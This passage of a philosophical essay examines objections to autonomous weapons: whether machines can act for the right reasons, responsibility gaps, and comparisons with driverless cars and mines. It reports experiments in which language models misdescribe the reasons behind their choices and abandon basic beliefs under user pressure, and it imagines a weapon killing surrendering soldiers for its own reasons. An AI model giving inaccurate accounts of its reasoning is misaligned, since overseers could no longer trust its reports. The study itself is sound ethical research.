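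Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, argues that Purves and his colleagues rely on an outdated picture of AI. He says a program that learns to play chess well becomes sensitive to the safety of the king, and a weapon could become sensitive to moral considerations in the same way. But an exposed king matters only to someone who is trying to win, whereas a man's surrender is a reason not to shoot him whatever the shooter is trying to do. A weapon might register surrender only as something that lowers its score. On functional accounts, this can be enough for acting for a moral reason if the score works in a sufficiently rich and flexible way. Purves and his colleagues would disagree, and better performance alone would not give them a reason to change their minds.

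### What experiments on language models add

In 2015 it was easy to assume that computers have no beliefs. Researchers have since tested that assumption, mainly on language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out of the game. They used some of the answers to infer a single number for each case, which they treated as the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of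 the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

The experimenters also worded the same decision in different ways. For someone who maximises expected gains, acting when the chance of an event exceeds one third is the same as accepting a bet on it at two to one. The weaker models shifted their threshold with the wording, while the strongest model tested in this way hardly did. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, had already reported that larger models pass checks on the consistency of their beliefs more often.

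Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. If they are right, these results are fairly direct evidence of belief. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. The beliefs in question are also about facts, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, while Scanlon's account requires the further attitude that the fact counts in favour of doing something.

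Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, come closer to testing whether models act for reasons. They had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each with four attributes rated low, medium or high. Each option was better than the other in some respect. From 400 such problems in each field, they estimated how much weight a model gave to each attribute, and these weights predicted 80.4 per cent of its choices in new problems. But when they asked the model which attribute had mattered most, its answer matched the one identified from the weights only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for an attribute named at random. The models hardly ever named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging.

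The mismatch does not show that the models had no reasons. The estimated weights are a reconstruction and may sometimes be wrong. People also misdescribe their own reasons. A corporal who fired in anger but says he fired to protect his section still fired for a reason. The result matters more to anyone who wants to check a weapon's reasons by asking for them. If a weapon explained each of the 105 killings on the road into town, and its explanations were no better than these, about 41 would name the wrong consideration.

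Soldiers are also supposed to have commitments that they do not give up under pressure. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models would hold on to five basic propositions, including that two and two make four, when a user kept pressing them without offering evidence about the proposition itself. In some conversations the models gave up these commitments or suspended judgement, though some newer models resisted for longer. This counts against regarding the commitments as core beliefs, but they do not conclude that the models have no core beliefs. A weapon that abandoned the rule against shooting prisoners because somebody kept pressing it to would fail Semler's third condition, since persistence is not a reason. People, including soldiers, sometimes give way to persistence too.

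None of these experiments involved a weapon, and none tested whether a model refrains from harming someone because doing so would be wrong. But they make it harder to take for granted that models lack belief-like states. Purves and his colleagues can still say that real belief requires consciousness, but they would have to defend that claim, which conflicts with most theories of belief.

### If the machine were conscious

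A year after the joint paper, Jenkins and Purves (2016) argued in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* that programming machines to make moral decisions reliably will be seriously difficult, whether or not the machines are conscious. Robots will plausibly lack capacities that people need for such decisions, such as empathy. The more robustly intelligent the machines are, the less this worry applies, but then they may have moral standing, meaning that we owe them consideration for their own sake, and it may be wrong to create them to do our bidding.

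If Semler is correct, a machine could avoid both difficulties by responding to moral reasons without being conscious. The fact that people need empathy does not show that machines need it. A machine without empathy would have to do by other means what empathy does for people, and the equality assumption supposes that it can.

The dilemma also clarifies the sense in which the right-reasons objection is non-contingent. Better decisions alone would not answer the objection, but it would no longer apply to a machine that acted for the right reasons. Such a machine could presumably act for the wrong reasons too. Young ranked machines above ordinary troops because machines can never kill out of hatred, but a machine with reasons of its own might do so.

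### Madock's paradox

Madock thinks that a machine good enough to be permissible would be useless. He sets out four claims, which run roughly as follows.

1. An army may deploy an AWS only if we can hold the AWS itself responsible.
2. We can hold something responsible only if it is capable of human-level moral reasoning.
3. Whatever can reason about morality that well is owed the same full consideration as a human being.
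4. What makes an AWS useful is that it can do difficult work without being owed such consideration.

Strictly speaking, the four claims can all be true, although he says they cannot. The first three imply that any AWS an army may permissibly deploy deserves as much consideration as a soldier, and the fourth suggests that such a machine would no longer be useful. A contradiction follows only if we add that some AWS is both useful and permissible to deploy. An opponent of the weapons can accept all four claims and regard the result as a good argument for a ban.

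The first claim is stricter than it needs to be. Madock takes it from Sparrow, who required only that somebody be responsible and considered the machine as one of three candidates. The fourth claim is also too strong, since armies find human soldiers useful even though soldiers deserve full consideration. Moral standing would remove the benefit of sparing soldiers, but not the benefit of greater accuracy. Suppose that machines replace the patrol on the road into town, and that four machines are destroyed where four soldiers would have died. If each machine matters as much as a soldier, the loss is just as great. But if the machines also wrongly kill two travellers where the soldiers would have killed five, three lives are still saved.

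Madock leaves two options. We can accept that our machines fall short of being full agents, along with any gaps in responsibility, reasons and respect that result. Or we can build full agents and treat them as we treat human beings.

### Zárdai's case against building such agents

In *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, Zárdai (2023) argues that we cannot hold a machine responsible if it is not much like a human being, so such a machine should not decide whom to kill. He thinks it would also be wrong to build a machine that is enough like a human being to be responsible if the only purpose is to send it to war. He would allow simple weapons in restricted settings, provided their operators fully understand how the weapons choose targets and can explain this to a tribunal.

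In his view, a responsible agent must be able to question its own values, make and revise plans, sympathise with others, know that it has something to lose, blame others, and understand blame. He assumes that anything with all these abilities would also be conscious, because several of them draw on felt experience.

Zárdai describes an American patrol in Afghanistan to show how feelings enter into military decisions. The soldiers expected an ambush, and a girl sent out to tend livestock kept looking towards them, apparently to locate them. He believes that the rules of war would have let them shoot her, and that compassion probably held them back. Perhaps it did, but killing her was unnecessary because the soldiers were able to disperse. A machine that observed the rule of necessity would therefore have spared her too. The example shows that compassion can lead people to the right decision,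 but it doesn't show that compassion is the only way to reach it.

Zárdai objects to making humanlike machines for war because they could be afraid and suffer, and would have no family to support and no later career to look forward to. He compares these machines to slaves. He answers the reply that human soldiers also suffer by saying that most of them have a life before and after the army. He leaves open whether we could make machines that lived full lives and served for only part of them.

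This is a strong reason not to manufacture such beings, but it leaves open what to do about one that already exists. If such a machine had other things it could do with its life, understood the war and volunteered, it is hard to see why it should be barred from a just war that human volunteers may join. Engineers might try to avoid the problem by building a machine that enjoyed combat and was never afraid. It would not be miserable, but they would have designed its whole character for an army's convenience, and most of us would object to raising a child that way.

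### Whether moral reasoning brings moral standing

Zárdai links moral responsibility to moral standing through consciousness, while Madock's third claim links moral reasoning directly to full consideration. Cogley describes a machine meant to have responsibility without standing. It could tell combatants from civilians, learn from experience and respond to criticism, but only within its military domain, and it would feel neither pleasure nor pain. It would also have what he calls "machine guilt", an internal state that represents the machine as having done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and that causes it to revise how it judges such acts in future.

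Cogley thinks that such a machine could deserve blame and that we could have reason to punish it. Sparrow had denied this, arguing that punishment requires suffering of a kind that would horrify us if we had inflicted it on someone innocent. Cogley grants that punishment may by definition have to harm the one punished, but he proposes doing much the same things to the machine anyway, such as disabling or destroying it in a way that expresses condemnation. If we hurt human offenders so that they learn, he thinks it is an advantage that a machine can learn without being hurt. He also thinks that anyone who wants offenders hurt for the enjoyment of it should give up that desire rather than worry that machines can't satisfy it.

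He also cites an experiment in which a robot called Robovie wrongly told people they had lost a game. Sixty-five per cent of them held it accountable to some degree, whereas nobody held a vending machine accountable. But the experimenters were secretly controlling the robot, and 71 per cent of participants believed it was acting on its own. The experiment shows that people readily blame robots, even ones that do not deserve it.

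His case for punishment is weaker than his case for blame. Punishing one machine would teach or deter other machines only if engineers had built them to learn from it, and the engineers could usually make the same correction directly. Punishment would still express public condemnation, but an army could do that just as well by admitting the wrong and compensating the victims' families.

Even so, his machine is a problem for Madock's argument. It reasons about morality only in its own domain, which casts doubt on the second claim, that responsibility requires human-level moral reasoning. The third claim would be false if a machine could have the full human range of moral reasoning and still deserve no consideration because it felt nothing. Whether it would deserve consideration depends on where moral standing comes from. If standing comes from the capacity to suffer, this machine would have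 none. But Kantians hold that rational agents are persons, whom nobody may use merely as means, and on their view the machine might have full standing without feeling anything. Babies have standing although they cannot reason about morality, which shows that such reasoning is not necessary for standing, but it could still be sufficient.

The right-reasons argument therefore depends on whether acting for moral reasons requires feeling. If it does, the objection applies to every unfeeling machine, and any machine that escapes it faces Zárdai's objection. If it does not, and moral standing depends on the capacity to suffer, an army could in principle have a machine that killed for the right reasons and could send it into danger without wronging it.

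The army might not be able to tell whether a machine had feelings, because one that behaved exactly like a feeling soldier might still feel nothing. Cogley says that we are obliged to try to find out. Suppose ministers thought there was a one in ten chance that each machine mattered as much as a soldier. Losing four machines would then count as an expected loss of 0.4 lives, compared with four lives for four soldiers, which still strongly favours using the machines. But armies would probably risk machines more freely than soldiers. If they lost forty machines where they would have lost four soldiers, the expected losses would be equal, and Riesen's assumption that losing a robot is not a moral loss would no longer hold.

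## Driverless cars, mines and a war fought only by machines: does the demand prove too much?

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also condemn something plainly acceptable. If it is wrong to let a machine decide who dies because it cannot act for the right reasons, then it may seem that we should also give up driverless cars, prefer a crude landmine to one that spares children, and object to a war in which only machines fight. Jenkins and Purves, two of the three authors, used this kind of argument in *Robots and Respect*, a response to Sparrow's paper of the same name, to claim that his distinction between autonomous weapons and the weapons armies already accept is illusory. Their own distinction can fairly be questioned in the same way.

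### Cars that have to choose whom to hit

Suppose a driverless car's brakes fail on a hill. It can go straight and hit three people on a crossing, or swerve and hit a man on the pavement. The car determines who is hit, and if machines cannot act for reasons, it does so for no reason.

Purves and his colleagues wanted an objection that would not apply to driverless cars. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, they thought that earlier objections to autonomous weapons were contingent and also counted against machines that most people welcome. They added in a note that not applying to driverless cars would be a virtue in an objection but not a requirement.

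They had good reason not to want to rule out driverless cars. They cited a 2014 report that Google's cars had driven more than 700,000 miles on public roads without an accident, and they would expect a human driver to have about 2.5 accidents over that distance. A driver of ordinary skill would have roughly an 8 per cent chance of having none, so the record was encouraging but not conclusive. They thought the cars did better because they made fewer empirical and practical mistakes, not because they had better moral judgement. But they expected autonomous weapons to improve on soldiers in the same way, which makes it harder to welcome the cars and reject the weapons.

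Dombrovszki reports that they relied on two differences between driverless cars and autonomous weapons. First, people build driverless cars to make traffic safer, and lethal choices are not part of everyday driving. Second, autonomous weapons make lethal decisions all the time, while cars make them only rarely.

Dombrovszki thinks philosophers apply a double standard, because almost every objection to autonomous weapons also counts against driverless cars. Critics doubt, for example, that a machine could tell a fighter from a civilian. He sees no reason to think this harder than what a car must do in a city, where it has to read a police officer's hand signals, cope with drivers who break the rules, and judge whether it may exceed the speed limit by 10%. He admits that enemies try to deceive each other while road users mostly want to be understood, but replies that everyone in a war wants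 fighters and civilians to be easy to tell apart, which is not true of guerrillas who hide among villagers. In any case, competence is not in question under the equality assumption, so his case against the right-reasons argument has to rest on what he says about frequency and purpose.

On frequency, he argues that combatants are legitimate targets, so we should count only the non-combatants whom a weapon kills by accident. Weapons would still do worse than cars by this measure, but he thinks only slightly. He also says that Purves and his colleagues need to say how many lethal decisions a machine may make in its lifetime.

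Counting only accidental deaths assumes the point at issue. The Racist Soldier kills only legitimate targets, and Purves and his colleagues object to him anyway. Anyone who agrees with them will count all 102 people whom the more accurate machine killed on the road into town, not just the two it killed by mistake. It would be fair to ask for a number if Purves and his colleagues needed a sharp line between permitted and forbidden machines. But a pro tanto reason doesn't require one, because each lethal decision can add some weight to the case against a machine.

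Suppose that human drivers in some country kill 1,000 people a year and that driverless cars would kill 400, four of them after a car had to choose whom to hit. Switching would then save 600 lives but involve four lethal decisions made without the right reasons, which is 150 lives saved per decision. On the road into town, the weapon saved one life for every 34 decisions. Driverless cars would therefore save 5,100 times as many lives per lethal decision as the weapon did. So one can accept the right-reasons argument, admit that it counts a little against driverless cars, and still support them wholeheartedly.

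Dombrovszki argues that autonomous weapons also serve desirable goals, since an army in a just war deploys them to protect innocent people and to reach peace sooner with fewer losses. He suspects that much of the hostility to the weapons comes from a dislike of war and of anything designed to kill. He is right about the ultimate goals, but the weapon reaches its goal by killing people, and the car does not. The car would have done its job perfectly if everyone in its path jumped clear, whereas the weapon would have failed if everyone it fired at escaped and went on fighting. It seems reasonable to care more about the reasons behind a death when somebody planned it than when everybody tried to avoid it. But the people who build and send the machine do the planning, and they can have the right reasons. The difference in purpose therefore gives the demand some support, but not enough.

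It may be better to ask whom the machine replaces. A driver whose brakes fail has perhaps a second to react and will usually swerve by reflex. If a driverless car swerves without acting for a reason, nothing of value is lost, because the driver would not have acted for one either. A soldier at a checkpoint often has time to consider the man in front of him, so if Purves and his colleagues are right, something is lost when a machine takes his place. But soldiers in an ambush also fire before they think, and a machine that replaced them would be open to little more objection than the driverless car.

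Dombrovszki also says that the likeness between autonomous weapons and the Sociopathic Soldier is "not a bug, but a feature", because armies want machines that follow directions precisely and have no moral sense. But a general who recruited sociopaths for their obedience could give the same defence, and it would not answer the objection that he should have recruited other people.

Purves and his colleagues have a fallback if their two differences fail. They say they would not ultimately be concerned if their argument ruled out driverless cars, because any artificial intelligence that could make morally serious decisions should have to meet a high bar, and it is plausible that no autonomous system could meet it. But if no machine could meet the bar, the country in the example would have to keep its human drivers and let 600 more people die every year. This position also fits badly with their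 concession that much better performance could outweigh their objection to weapons. They would do better to say that the cars meet the bar easily because they save so many lives for each lethal decision.

They also considered whether passengers give up too much control, and answered that a passenger gives up less than he would on a bus or an airliner, because he chooses the destination and can take the wheel back. That may be a good answer for passengers, but it doesn't apply to pedestrians, who made none of these choices.

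Dombrovszki concludes that without a morally relevant difference between autonomous weapons and other potentially lethal AI, we should either look forward to both or reject both. He has shown that the paper he criticizes does not identify a sharp line between them. But a difference of degree can be morally relevant, and this one is large enough to justify accepting driverless cars while rejecting a weapon that is only slightly better than soldiers.

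### Mines that tell soldiers from villagers

Landmines pose a more awkward problem, because improving the weapon is what gives rise to the objection. A simple anti-personnel mine explodes under whoever steps on it. Suppose a mine had a camera and software, and exploded only when it identified an enemy soldier. Purves and his colleagues concede in a note that their argument implies at least one serious pro tanto objection to this mine that does not apply to the simple one. Only the improved mine chooses whom to kill, and it chooses without the right reasons.

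They do not conclude that armies should keep using simple mines. Simple mines often violate the principle of distinction, so a mine that could tell legitimate targets from others would be a moral improvement in that respect. They say we must weigh this improvement against their objection before reaching a verdict.

Suppose that over a year the simple mines along a front would kill 40 enemy soldiers and 20 villagers, while improved mines would kill the same 40 soldiers and two villagers. The improved mines would make 42 lethal decisions without the right reasons and save 18 villagers, or one for every 2.3 decisions. It is hard to imagine anyone telling the villagers they must keep living with the simple mines so that no machine makes a choice. In an ordinary minefield, then, one can still object to machines killing without the right reasons and sensibly prefer the improved mines.

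Their view is less plausible where the improved mine saves nobody. *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow's rejoinder to Jenkins and Purves, points out that armies can use anti-personnel mines to defend fixed installations, in marked areas fenced off from civilians. Suppose that only enemy soldiers ever cross the fence. Both kinds of mine would then kill the same soldiers, so nothing would outweigh the objection to the improved one. If the mines cost the same, their view implies that the army ought to prefer the one that cannot tell a soldier from a child. Most people would surely be indifferent, or would choose the improved mine in case a civilian got through the fence. The soldiers who die there have no reason to prefer the simple mine either.

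Purves and his colleagues could reply that a simple mine decides nothing, so the only decision behind each death was made by the engineers who laid it, and they had reasons. But their reason was to stop enemy soldiers, which applies to a soldier who steps on the mine and not to a villager who does. A mine that explodes only under soldiers kills only people to whom that reason applies. On the ridge, the colonel's reason for ordering the attack seemed to extend to the fighters whom the machine killed. If the engineers' reason extends in the same way to the people their mines kill, the demand for right reasons favours the improved mine.

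It is also hard to say when a mine begins to choose. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow describes a spectrum of lethal autonomous operations, with mines that "decide" to explode when a pressure sensor is triggered at one end and human beings at the other. Engineers could set a mine to ignore any weight under 40 kilograms, so that it spared small children. They could then add a microphone that listened for boots, then a camera, and finally a learned system that recognised uniforms. Somewhere in this series the mine starts to make choices that no engineer made or could foresee. If the objection applies in full from that point, a small software update could make a mine seriously worse in one respect while saving lives. If the objection grows gradually, it is probably slight for any mine, because even a sophisticated one has little to decide.

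The gradual view seems better. It also fits the position of Purves and his colleagues fairly well, because their objection still applies in full to a machine that has to judge a thousand different people at a checkpoint. But the view is hard to reconcile with their description of the objection to the improved mine as serious.

An army could also refuse both kinds of mine. The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, defined as those designed to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. A mine that picked out soldiers would therefore probably still be illegal for states that belong to the treaty. Dombrovszki lists landmines, blinding lasers and expanding bullets as exceptions to a just defender's right to use whatever weapons it likes. But people object to mines largely because they kill civilians, and a mine that reliably spared civilians would escape much of that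 criticism.

### Madock's war without soldiers

Madock asks us to take any present war and imagine that all the humans could stay at home. States have agreed in advance that only machines will fight, in a zone without civilians, where they can damage only each other and other government property. The machines observe *jus in bello* and follow eleven principles on autonomous weapons that the United Nations has adopted. The war is not unjust, and its outcome will not bring a tyrant to power. Madock calls this the ideal warfare scenario and thinks it unlikely but logically possible. He compares it to a duel in which champions fight in place of the parties and both sides accept the result.

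He uses it against the right-reasons argument, which he calls the reasons account. His objection is a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes a claim by deriving a contradiction from it.

1. Suppose that the ideal warfare scenario comes about.
2. Suppose also that the reasons account is true.
3. A war in which nobody dies is morally permissible (from 1).
4. So the ideal warfare scenario is permissible (from 1 and 3).
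5. The scenario involves deploying AWS.
6. The reasons account makes deploying an AWS impermissible, because an AWS cannot act for the right reasons (from 2).
7. So the scenario is impermissible (from 2 and 5).

Lines 4 and 7 contradict each other, so we have to give up one of the assumptions. Madock gives up the reasons account. He makes a parallel argument against Sparrow's view that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy.

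The claim that a war without death is permissible is too broad. German troops occupied Austria in March 1938 without meeting armed resistance, and the occupation was still wrong. Madock has stipulated that his war involves no injustice, so he can restrict the claim to such wars. The restricted claim is very plausible, but it is close to true by definition, and Madock himself says that he has defined the scenario as permissible. This is not a serious fault, because few people would condemn a war that neither harmed nor wronged anyone.

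Line 6 is a more serious problem. In the passage that Madock quotes, Purves and his colleagues object that autonomous weapons would not act for the right reasons "in making decisions about life and death". In the ideal war, the machines make no such decisions, because there is nobody in the zone. A machine that fires at another machine decides only to destroy government property. It may do this for no reason, but an automatic press also crushes old cars for no reason, and nobody thinks the press ought to have reasons. The right-reasons argument assumes that the weapon decides that particular people should die. These machines make no such decision, so the argument does not condemn them and no contradiction arises.

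Line 6 also treats a pro tanto reason as a prohibition. Suppose that some people wander into the zone and the machines kill ten of them, while a war between soldiers would have killed 20,000. The objection now applies to ten killings, but it could make the war of machines worse than the war of soldiers only if each decision to kill counted for about as much as 2,000 lives. The reductio would refute someone who thought it was always wrong to use autonomous weapons, whatever their targets and however many lives they saved, but Purves and his colleagues do not think that.

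Madock could try to repair the argument by putting people back into the war. Suppose one state breaks the agreement and sends soldiers, so the other state's machines have to decide which of them to kill. The objection would then apply, as it does not when the zone has no people in it. But people would die in the war, so Madock could not use line 3 to show that it was permissible, and he would need some other way to refute the objection.

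He adds that removing every autonomous weapon from a war would not make the war permissible, and that wars were terrible long before such technology existed. This is true, but Purves and his colleagues do not claim that the machines are what makes war wrong. There are good reasons not to use poison gas, even though removing it from a war would not make the war permissible either.

### Lives against reasons

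Madock also claims, independently of the reductio, that minimising harm and suffering to human beings matters most in any armed conflict. He thinks reasons, respect and responsibility are at best indirectly related to justice in war and at worst irrelevant to it. He admits that his scenario leaves nobody to hold responsible if something goes wrong, but considers this a minor drawback compared with saving countless lives.

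The scenario supports the view that lives matter more than reasons. Nearly everyone would prefer a war with no deaths to a war with 20,000 deaths, all of them for the right reasons. But this does not show that reasons are irrelevant. A man who would let his house burn down to save his daughter may still care about the house. To test whether reasons matter at all, we need a case in which the same people die either way. The colonel choosing between two equally reliable riflemen faced such a case, and he seemed to have some reason to choose the one who understood what he was doing.

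Saving lives does not always come first either. Surrendering as soon as an invader crosses the border would often save many lives, at least for a time, but just war theory still permits a country to fight. Madock avoids this conflict by stipulating that the outcome will not lead to tyranny. In actual wars, people often fight over who will govern them, and many consider this worth dying for. So some things can outweigh saving lives, although it is hard to believe that the moral worth of a justified killing often does.

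One can agree with Madock about this without adding up lives. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) say in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that earlier defenders of autonomous weapons relied on consequences. Simpson and Müller base their own defense on what they call the non-aggregative structure of right in just war theory. Roughly, this means that we cannot justify wronging one person just by adding up the benefits to many others. On such a view, a single conscript can still complain that he will die if his army keeps the machines at home. It would be a poor answer to tell him that he has to go because he will kill for better reasons than a machine would.

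Some opponents of the weapons take this point seriously. J. L. M. Brand wants a total ban for a different reason, based on the duties that fighters owe each other. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Brand admits that it would be difficult to put the philosophical objection first if autonomous weapons could reduce casualties by even 10 per cent. Brand replies that military strategy, not rogue soldiers, causes most unlawful deaths, and that changing strategy can reduce casualties significantly, so an army might save lives without the machines.

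This reply reduces the benefit of the machines but does not necessarily remove it. Suppose an army's present strategy would kill 1,000 civilians, a better one would kill 700, and machines would prevent a tenth of the deaths under either. The machines would save 100 people if the army kept its present strategy and 70 if it changed. The army ought to change its strategy in any case, but saving those 70 people would still be a reason to use the machines.

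Madock says that his paper does not advocate deploying autonomous weapons. He wants philosophers to search harder for whatever makes their use wrong, and he allows that the answer may be that a human must always make the decision behind a lethal attack. If so, his ideal war is a poor case to study, because it contains no lethal attacks. A more useful case would be a war in which one state can afford machines and the other has to send soldiers. The people spared would mostly be the richer state's, and the machines would again have to decide which of the poorer state's people to kill.

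## The bombed column of surrendering soldiers: who answers for the machine's errors

Suppose an autonomous aircraft finds a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The aircraft registers this correctly but bombs them anyway. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom we should try for the crime. He stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion in the aircraft's orders. The aircraft had reasons, but not good ones. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or aimed to frighten the enemy troops watching. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible when the aircraft does it, and that armies therefore should not use such weapons.

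### The programmer, the officer and the machine

Sparrow's main premise is that an army fights justly only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes, especially civilian deaths. Otherwise, he thinks, we treat the enemy like vermin. The relatives of the dead also deserve to know who was responsible and why. A court cannot try a war crime without a defendant, so armies would have less reason to obey the rules.

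The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case whoever sends it into battle accepts that risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience will make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor controlled. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom we do not hold responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

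The officer who sent the aircraft looks like a better candidate. When a shell lands off target, we hold the officer who ordered the barrage responsible, even though he did not intend the deaths. But an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, and the officer's orders influence but do not determine that choice. Sparrow thinks that the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame the officer. He also rules out blaming the machine, because he thinks we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and can punish it only if it can suffer. Cogley disagrees, and would blame a machine that felt nothing.

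Child soldiers raise a similar difficulty. A boy with a rifle makes choices that his commanding officer does not control, but he is too young to bear full responsibility for them. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to remain in the same position for the foreseeable future. An army could declare the officer responsible, but it might punish him for something he could not control. Sparrow concludes that using the weapons is unfair either to their victims or to the officer.

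Sparrow's argument relies on the claim that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This seems too strong. If a nightclub owner hires a doorman with a history of violence, and the doorman breaks a customer's jaw, we blame both the doorman, who chose to do it, and the owner. Sparrow could reply that the owner is responsible only for the hiring, not the blow. But the customer can still reasonably demand an explanation from the owner, and could do so even if the doorman were a machine.

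### Fewer wrongful deaths, or none

The equality assumption does not remove the problem, because a machine that only equals the patrol on the road into town still wrongly kills five people. Suppose the soldiers made honest mistakes in three of their five wrongful killings and were reckless or angry in the other two. We could ask a soldier to account for each of the five deaths, but we could blame someone for only two. If Sparrow is right, we could do neither for any of the five deaths a machine caused. In practice, replacing the patrol would lose less accountability than this suggests, because soldiers often don't report each other. If culpable killings came to light only as often as soldiers in the Iraq survey said they would report them, about one of the two killers would face an inquiry.

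Machines might make inquiries easier. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), an essay from DKI APCSS, an American defence institute in Hawaii, points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, while AI systems can record what information they considered and which options they rejected. Such a record would not excuse a commander, and could provide evidence against him. This is plausible for the orders he gave and the warnings he ignored. But if Sparrow is right that nobody did wrong, a perfect record would only confirm that there is no culprit.

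If the machine wrongly kills two people instead of five, the responsibility gap covers two deaths, and if it never kills wrongly, there is no gap in the usual sense. Cogley accepts that flawless robots would make no mistakes to worry about, but is certain that real ones will sometimes make them. Sparrow's premise covers enemy fighters as well as civilians, so he might say someone must also answer for the deaths of the 100 attackers. But the officer who ordered the machine to stop attackers can explain why each of them died. The objection therefore matters mainly for wrongful deaths, and it weakens as these become rarer. The right-reasons argument, by contrast, also applies to the 100 justified killings.

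Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are regrettable accidents for which nobody is responsible. He condemns a weapon only if nobody is typically responsible for its casualties, and he thinks anti-personnel mines fail this test. But a machine that wrongly killed one person in a million would also fail if nobody could answer for that one death, and that is hard to accept. If the patrol wrongly kills five people and the machine two, an army that keeps the patrol lets three more people die so that someone can be responsible. Most of the travellers would surely prefer a better chance of surviving to having someone answer for their deaths.

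A more practical concern is that people who expect to answer for errors have a reason to prevent them. If nobody were responsible, an army might neglect maintenance or keep using a machine after the enemy had changed its uniforms, and the two wrongful deaths might become eight. The equality assumption fixes the error rate, but a real army has to work to keep it down. This is a good reason to make somebody responsible before the machine is used, but not necessarily a reason against using it.

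### Blame for bridges, drugs and robots

Simpson and Müller offer a way to assign this responsibility. (This is Thomas Simpson, not the James Simpson who criticised the right-reasons argument in *Res Publica*.) They deny that the use of child soldiers leaves a gap in responsibility. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries, and he and his lieutenants are plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give people a task they aren't competent to do, just as it is negligent to let a learner drive alone.

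Simpson and Müller accept that there was a responsibility gap when two ten-year-old boys murdered the British toddler James Bulger in 1993, assuming that the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But an army arms and sends out the autonomous aircraft it launches, whereas nobody had armed those boys or sent them to do anything.

For less independent machines, whose goals the programmers have fixed, Simpson and Müller borrow the idea of a tolerance level from engineering. This is the reliability we require of a product after weighing the cost of making it safer against its value and the harm its failures would do. Suppose a bridge is meant for vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, she is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if the heaviest rain in 300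 years destroys a bridge that met every requirement, nobody is to blame, because building it to withstand such rain would have been a waste of money.

A weapon is like a drug in that one failure does not show whether it is reliable enough. Suppose that no more than one patient in 1,000 should suffer hallucinations from the malaria drug mefloquine. When one patient hallucinates, we cannot tell whether the drug meets this standard until we know how many others took it and how many of them hallucinated. If it does, its maker may owe the patient compensation but is not to blame. Simpson and Müller accept that robots could likewise kill innocent people without anyone being to blame.

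Suppose regulators license a machine to guard the road on condition that it wrongly kills no more than three people in 1,000. If it wrongly kills eight, somebody has failed. The engineers may have built it badly, the officials may not have tested it properly, or an officer may have used it in a crowded market, where it wasn't licensed to operate. If it wrongly kills two, nobody is to blame, though the army may still owe the families compensation.

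The army can need a long time to find out which machine it has. A machine with a true rate of two wrongful deaths per 1,000 people would, by chance, wrongly kill more than three people in about one in seven batches of 1,000. Over 10,000 people, it would have less than a 2 per cent chance of exceeding 30 wrongful deaths, so investigators who counted more than 30 could be fairly confident that the true rate was higher than two. But by then a machine with a true rate of eight would have wrongly killed about 80 people.

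### Who bears the risk

Unlike drivers who cross a bridge or patients who take a drug, the people on the road never agreed to the risk. The machine also seems to protect the army's soldiers by shifting danger onto enemy civilians. One might conclude that the tolerance level should be zero, so that someone is to blame for every civilian the machine kills.

Simpson and Müller reply that the civilians may benefit as well. People who live below a new dam face a new risk that it will burst, but they are better off if the dam makes them less likely to drown overall. Similarly, they argue, an army may use robots only if they put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would. The risk must also be as low as the technology allows, so an army must keep improving its machines even once they are slightly better than soldiers.

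The patrol wrongly kills five of the 900 people on the road who are not attackers, a risk of one in 180. A machine that wrongly kills two reduces the risk to one in 450, so it meets the first condition. A machine that wrongly killed five would fail, because Simpson and Müller require a lower risk than the patrol's. Taken strictly, their argument therefore does not permit a machine that only equals soldiers. This seems too demanding, because it is hard to see who could complain if the machine spared four soldiers and left every traveller's risk unchanged.

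A policy can lower the average risk but distribute risk unfairly. Simpson and Müller discuss an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a one in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 will probably die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 die. Another nearly eliminates the risk for 19 million people but makes it five times as great for the remaining million, and 11 die. The second policy saves more lives, but Lenman objects that it sacrifices some people's safety for the sake of others. He thinks anyone who imposes a risk must be able to justify it to each person who bears it.

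Simpson and Müller think that robots pass this test because they reduce the risk to civilians while eliminating it for soldiers. But robots may not reduce the risk to every civilian. Suppose the patrol's mistakes fall evenly on everyone, while both of the machine's victims are among the 20 farmers with irrigation pipes. The machine then raises each farmer's risk from one in 180 to one in ten, so by Lenman's standard using it is unfair to the farmers, even though it saves three lives.

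The army could have the machine call a soldier whenever it sees someone carrying a long object. If soldiers misjudge farmers no more often than they misjudge other people, the expected number of wrongful deaths falls to about 0.1, and nobody is in more danger than before. An army that knew about the pipes and did nothing like this would deserve blame even if its machine stayed within the permitted rate.

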